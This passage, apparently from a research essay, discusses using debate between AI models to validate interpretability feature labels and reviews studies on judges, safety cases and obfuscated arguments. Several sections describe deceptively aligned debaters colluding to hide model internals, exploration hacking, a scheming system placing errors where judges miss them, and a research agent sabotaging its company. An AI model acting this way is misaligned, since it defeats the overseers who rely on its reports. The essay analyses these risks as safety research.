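These proposals quickly raise the problem of labels. Suppose Bob shows the judge that a certain feature was active while Alice made a claim, and calls it the feature for "knowingly false statements". Alice can answer that the feature represents "surprising statements". The judge has to decide which label is right before they can use Bob's evidence. Debates about a model's internals therefore need a way to settle disputes over labels.

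### A debate over one feature

Suppose a chatbot has a feature that is most active when the bot reassures people about their symptoms. The overseer wants the bot to flatter its users less and must decide whether to ablate this feature. Alice labels it "medical advice", and Bob labels it "advice the user wants to hear". Both labels fit all of the examples that activate the feature most strongly. If Alice is right, ablation would damage the bot's medical answers and leave the flattery in place.

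Each debater proposes one test input and one ablation. Both then predict the results of all four tests before anyone runs the model.

| Test | Proposed by | Alice's prediction | Bob's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot tells a user with liver damage to stop drinking | Alice | Feature is active | Feature is off |
| The bot praises a plan to buy mugs for $5 and sell them for $4 | Bob | Feature is off | Feature is active |
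| Ablate the feature and ask for the usual dose of a common painkiller | Alice | Answer gets worse | No change |
| Ablate the feature and ask for an opinion on the mug plan | Bob | Bot still praises the plan | Bot points out the loss |

The judge chooses the last test because it measures the effect the overseer cares about, and because anyone can see that the plan loses a dollar on every mug. If the unedited bot calls the plan excellent and the edited bot points out the loss, Bob wins. To decide this, the judge only has to read two short answers and do one subtraction.

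We can quantify this if the debaters also state how confident they are. Suppose Alice gave a 10% chance to the result that occurred, and Bob gave it 90%. A judge who began with no preference should now favour Bob's label by 9 to 1. A second, independent test with the same probabilities and result would raise the odds to 81 to 1.

Those odds compare only the two proposed labels. A third label, "praise", predicts the same result as Bob's, but nobody proposed it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) makes this point about groups of models that solve reasoning problems together. Debate can help only if a debater proposes a correct answer and the procedure for choosing a winner then selects it, instead of counting how many models repeat each proposal.

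The overseer could reduce this risk by letting Bob attack Alice's label without having to defend a rival label. After Bob wins, a new critic might test Bob's label with a user who asks for harsh criticism and gets it. That advice is what the user wants to hear, but it isn't praise. If the feature stays off, Bob's label is also wrong.

An agent working alone can already design experiments like these to test a label, but it isn't rewarded for finding one that would disprove its own proposal. In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for finding that experiment. The judge's job is also easier, because the judge only has to recognise the result of the decisive test, not come up with the test.

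### Where the debate stalls

The mug test works because the judge knows the plan is bad. Suppose instead that a patient hopes an untried combination of two drugs will cure them. The bot recommends the combination, but advises against it when a certain feature is ablated. Alice's label for this feature is "sound medical judgement", and Bob's is again "advice the user wants to hear". Both predicted the change. Alice argues that the ablation made the bot a worse doctor, and Bob that it made the bot more honest.

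The judge needs to know whether the drugs work, and running the model again won't help because nobody disputes what it did. Alice and Bob can keep narrowing the dispute, perhaps until it depends on whether one drug blocks a certain enzyme, which the judge may be able to look up. If no one has measured that, the debate ends with two predictions and no fact to test them against. A dispute over whether the right label is "true" or "what experts believe" would stall in the same way on every question where the two differ.

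The debaters could look at cases where the right advice is known and unwelcome, such as telling the drinker with liver damage to stop drinking. If the feature is active in those cases, that is evidence against Bob's label. But this evidence comes from familiar medicine, and the overseer would have to assume that the feature plays the same role in cases beyond any doctor's knowledge.

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to admit ignorance in such cases. The judge should reward a debater who argues successfully that the question can't yet be settled. An overseer who learned that a label was unsettled would know not to base an edit on it. The judge has to be strict, though, since debate is useless if claiming ignorance always wins.

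Irving and colleagues also worry about arguments that depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. A judge can sometimes check that each step follows from the last without knowing what the terms mean, as in a formal proof. This is much harder with informal reasoning. If a feature represents something people have no concept for, Alice and Bob might both identify it precisely but be unable to explain the question to the judge.

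### Debaters that share a goal

Debate depends on each model having a reason to expose the other. A commenter on Ngo's list objected that debaters might be deceptively aligned, meaning they behave well in training while pursuing other goals. Two such models might each prefer that people not know what goes on inside models like them. They would then have no reason to expose each other, however good their access to weights and activations. The commenter thought that setting this problem aside "seems to assume away the hard part".

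The reply was that no technique would look useful if it had to prevent every catastrophe, and that a better question is whether debate raises the level of capability at which things go wrong, ideally far enough for AI systems to take over much of the alignment work. The commenter agreed that this position was coherent but doubted that AI systems would make major advances in alignment before they became dangerous.

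Training pushes against such an alliance, because a debater that keeps quiet about a winning argument loses the debate and the reward. But training can only reinforce what a model sometimes does. If Bob reveals Alice's weakness in one debate out of a thousand, training can make this more common, but it can't if Bob never reveals it. When a model avoids a rewarding strategy so that training won't strengthen it, researchers call this exploration hacking.

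Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to prove to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
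2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause a disaster.

Exploration hacking threatens the first claim, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Bob soon starts winning much more often, Alice had probably not been playing as well as it could. Another idea is to use interpretability to predict whether training has stopped because the debaters have run out of better strategies or because they failed to explore. An overseer using debate to validate feature labels could not rely heavily on this second idea, since it might depend on the same interpretations the debate is supposed to check.

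The fourth claim also fits some edits poorly. Suppose debate labels a million features and gets 1% of them wrong. If the 10,000 errors fall at random, most will do little harm, but Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that a scheming system could place its errors where the judge can't catch them. An overseer who makes small, reversible edits and watches the results can tolerate a few errors. But if the overseer releases a powerful model because its one dangerous feature has supposedly been removed, a single wrong label could be enough to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch can support a strong argument for safety today, even when a few errors are tolerable.

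Debaters could also undermine the check without having a hidden goal. Two debaters who see each other's arguments might both learn that a certain trick works on the judge. Each would then gain more by using the trick than by explaining it to the judge.

### Vague claims and overlong arguments

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran trial debates at OpenAI in which people played all the roles (*Writeup*). The debates were about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

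Free discussion didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest experts dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered away from the weak parts of their case. When the researchers made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time, the dishonest ones exploited ambiguity and later said they had meant whatever suited their case.

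Feature labels are vulnerable to this tactic. If Bob's label fails the test with harsh criticism, Bob can say that the user secretly wanted praise. Predictions made in advance help, because "the feature will be off" is hard to reinterpret. Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination, in which a debater may question several copies of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the copies can't communicate with each other. If Bob's label has a definite meaning, all the copies should agree on whether it covers a user who asks for criticism. If they disagree, Alice can show the judge the contradiction.

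Cross-examination didn't solve another problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice presents an argument with a thousand parts, one of which is false. Bob may be sure there is a mistake but unable to find it. Under the usual rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't point to a flaw, so Alice wins. Alice could build such an argument for a label by claiming that the feature acts through a thousand others, each with its own label.

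One answer is to require the whole argument in writing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem (on the order of $T \log T$ steps for a solution of $T$ steps), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$. But the debater must be able to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check with enough time. A model that recognises what a feature represents, much as people recognise a face, may have no such steps to write down.

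*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If neither of them knows where it is, he can assign cautious probabilities, and Alice can't show that any particular one is unreasonable.

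This protection has a cost, because some correct arguments now fail too. Suppose a label is right only if 100 separate claims are all true, and Bob gives each of them 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A tiny doubt about each claim has become a large doubt about the label. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities assigned to its claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it has a stable argument. If it doesn't have one, the procedure rejects the claim being argued for, which makes the procedure less useful but not less safe.

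A label might instead be supported by the average result of 100 separate experiments. If Bob lowers the expected result of each by one point, the average falls by only one point. A label backed by many independent tests should therefore do better in this kind of debate than one backed by a long chain of reasoning through a circuit.

The theory of debate is still changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the definition of stability in an earlier version of their paper caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. Buhl and colleagues had written their safety case with the paper's protocol in mind.

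### Do judges reach the right answer?

All of these protocols end with a judge, who can be wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's correction may fail because it rests on facts that both debaters know but the judge doesn't believe. Possible remedies include having several judges vote, training judges, and limiting debate to questions that people judge well.

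In many experiments on debate, the debaters have read a story and the judge hasn't. In one set, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies, with human and AI judges, and reports that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. When people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

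Experiments that hide the story from the judge may overstate how much debate helps, because a second debater brings out quotations that a lone consultant would leave out. In a dispute over a label, the judge can already see the text, the label and the feature's value, and the difficulty is working out what they mean together.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a situation closer to this one. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In the debates, a critic as strong as the first model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. In the consultancies, only the first model argued. The solver was sometimes much stronger than the judge. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini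 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2, possibly chance |

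Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had responded, taking its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

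Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. If this holds for labels, an overseer could ask one strong critic for the best counterexample and run it, without a long debate. Programs are a favourable case, however, because a judge can trace what the code does with a particular input. A judge can check claims about when a feature is active in a similar way, but not claims about whether advice is sound, and they didn't test any claims of that kind.

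Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. People corrected their first opinions after a debate. Hearing from a single consultant didn't help them, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Most of the weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain from debate, and the results varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% in another, although that drop could be chance.

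Judging a million debates about feature labels, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict human verdicts and having people judge only a sample of debates. Most labels would then depend on an AI judge, and the overseer would again need to know whether to trust that judge.

Weak judges may do better with a more cooperative procedure than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from only one pair of models. The procedure is also risky when the overseer doesn't trust the models, because two models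 trying to mislead the judge can simply agree.

### Models that work on labels together

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of debate on feature labels. The closest work uses cooperating agents. In Liu, Miao and colleagues' *NeuronScope* (2026), one agent reads the text that most strongly activates a neuron and drafts a broad explanation. A second agent splits the draft into simple conditions, and a third groups those that mean the same thing. A fourth rewrites the explanation for each group over about five rounds, using a score for how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

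The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested in three models. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619. These gains are relative to the same system without its last agent, which had been working to raise this kind of score. No agent was assigned to prove another wrong, so the result is evidence that feedback from the model under study helps, but not that debate does.

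NeuronScope's results also suggest that two competing labels can both be partly right. NeuronScope found about five distinct meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. SAE features should have fewer, but some will have more than one. If a feature is active for both medical advice and flattery, Alice and Bob can each produce a test that the other's label fails. A judge who must name a winner will then choose a label that omits one of those meanings. The rules should let the judge accept both labels or neither.

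Simply asking models to criticise one another may achieve little. *When Debate Helps* notes that group discussion among models often does no better than a majority vote. A debate over a label differs because it gives one model the specific job of finding a test that the label fails. Whether this improves the labels is untested.
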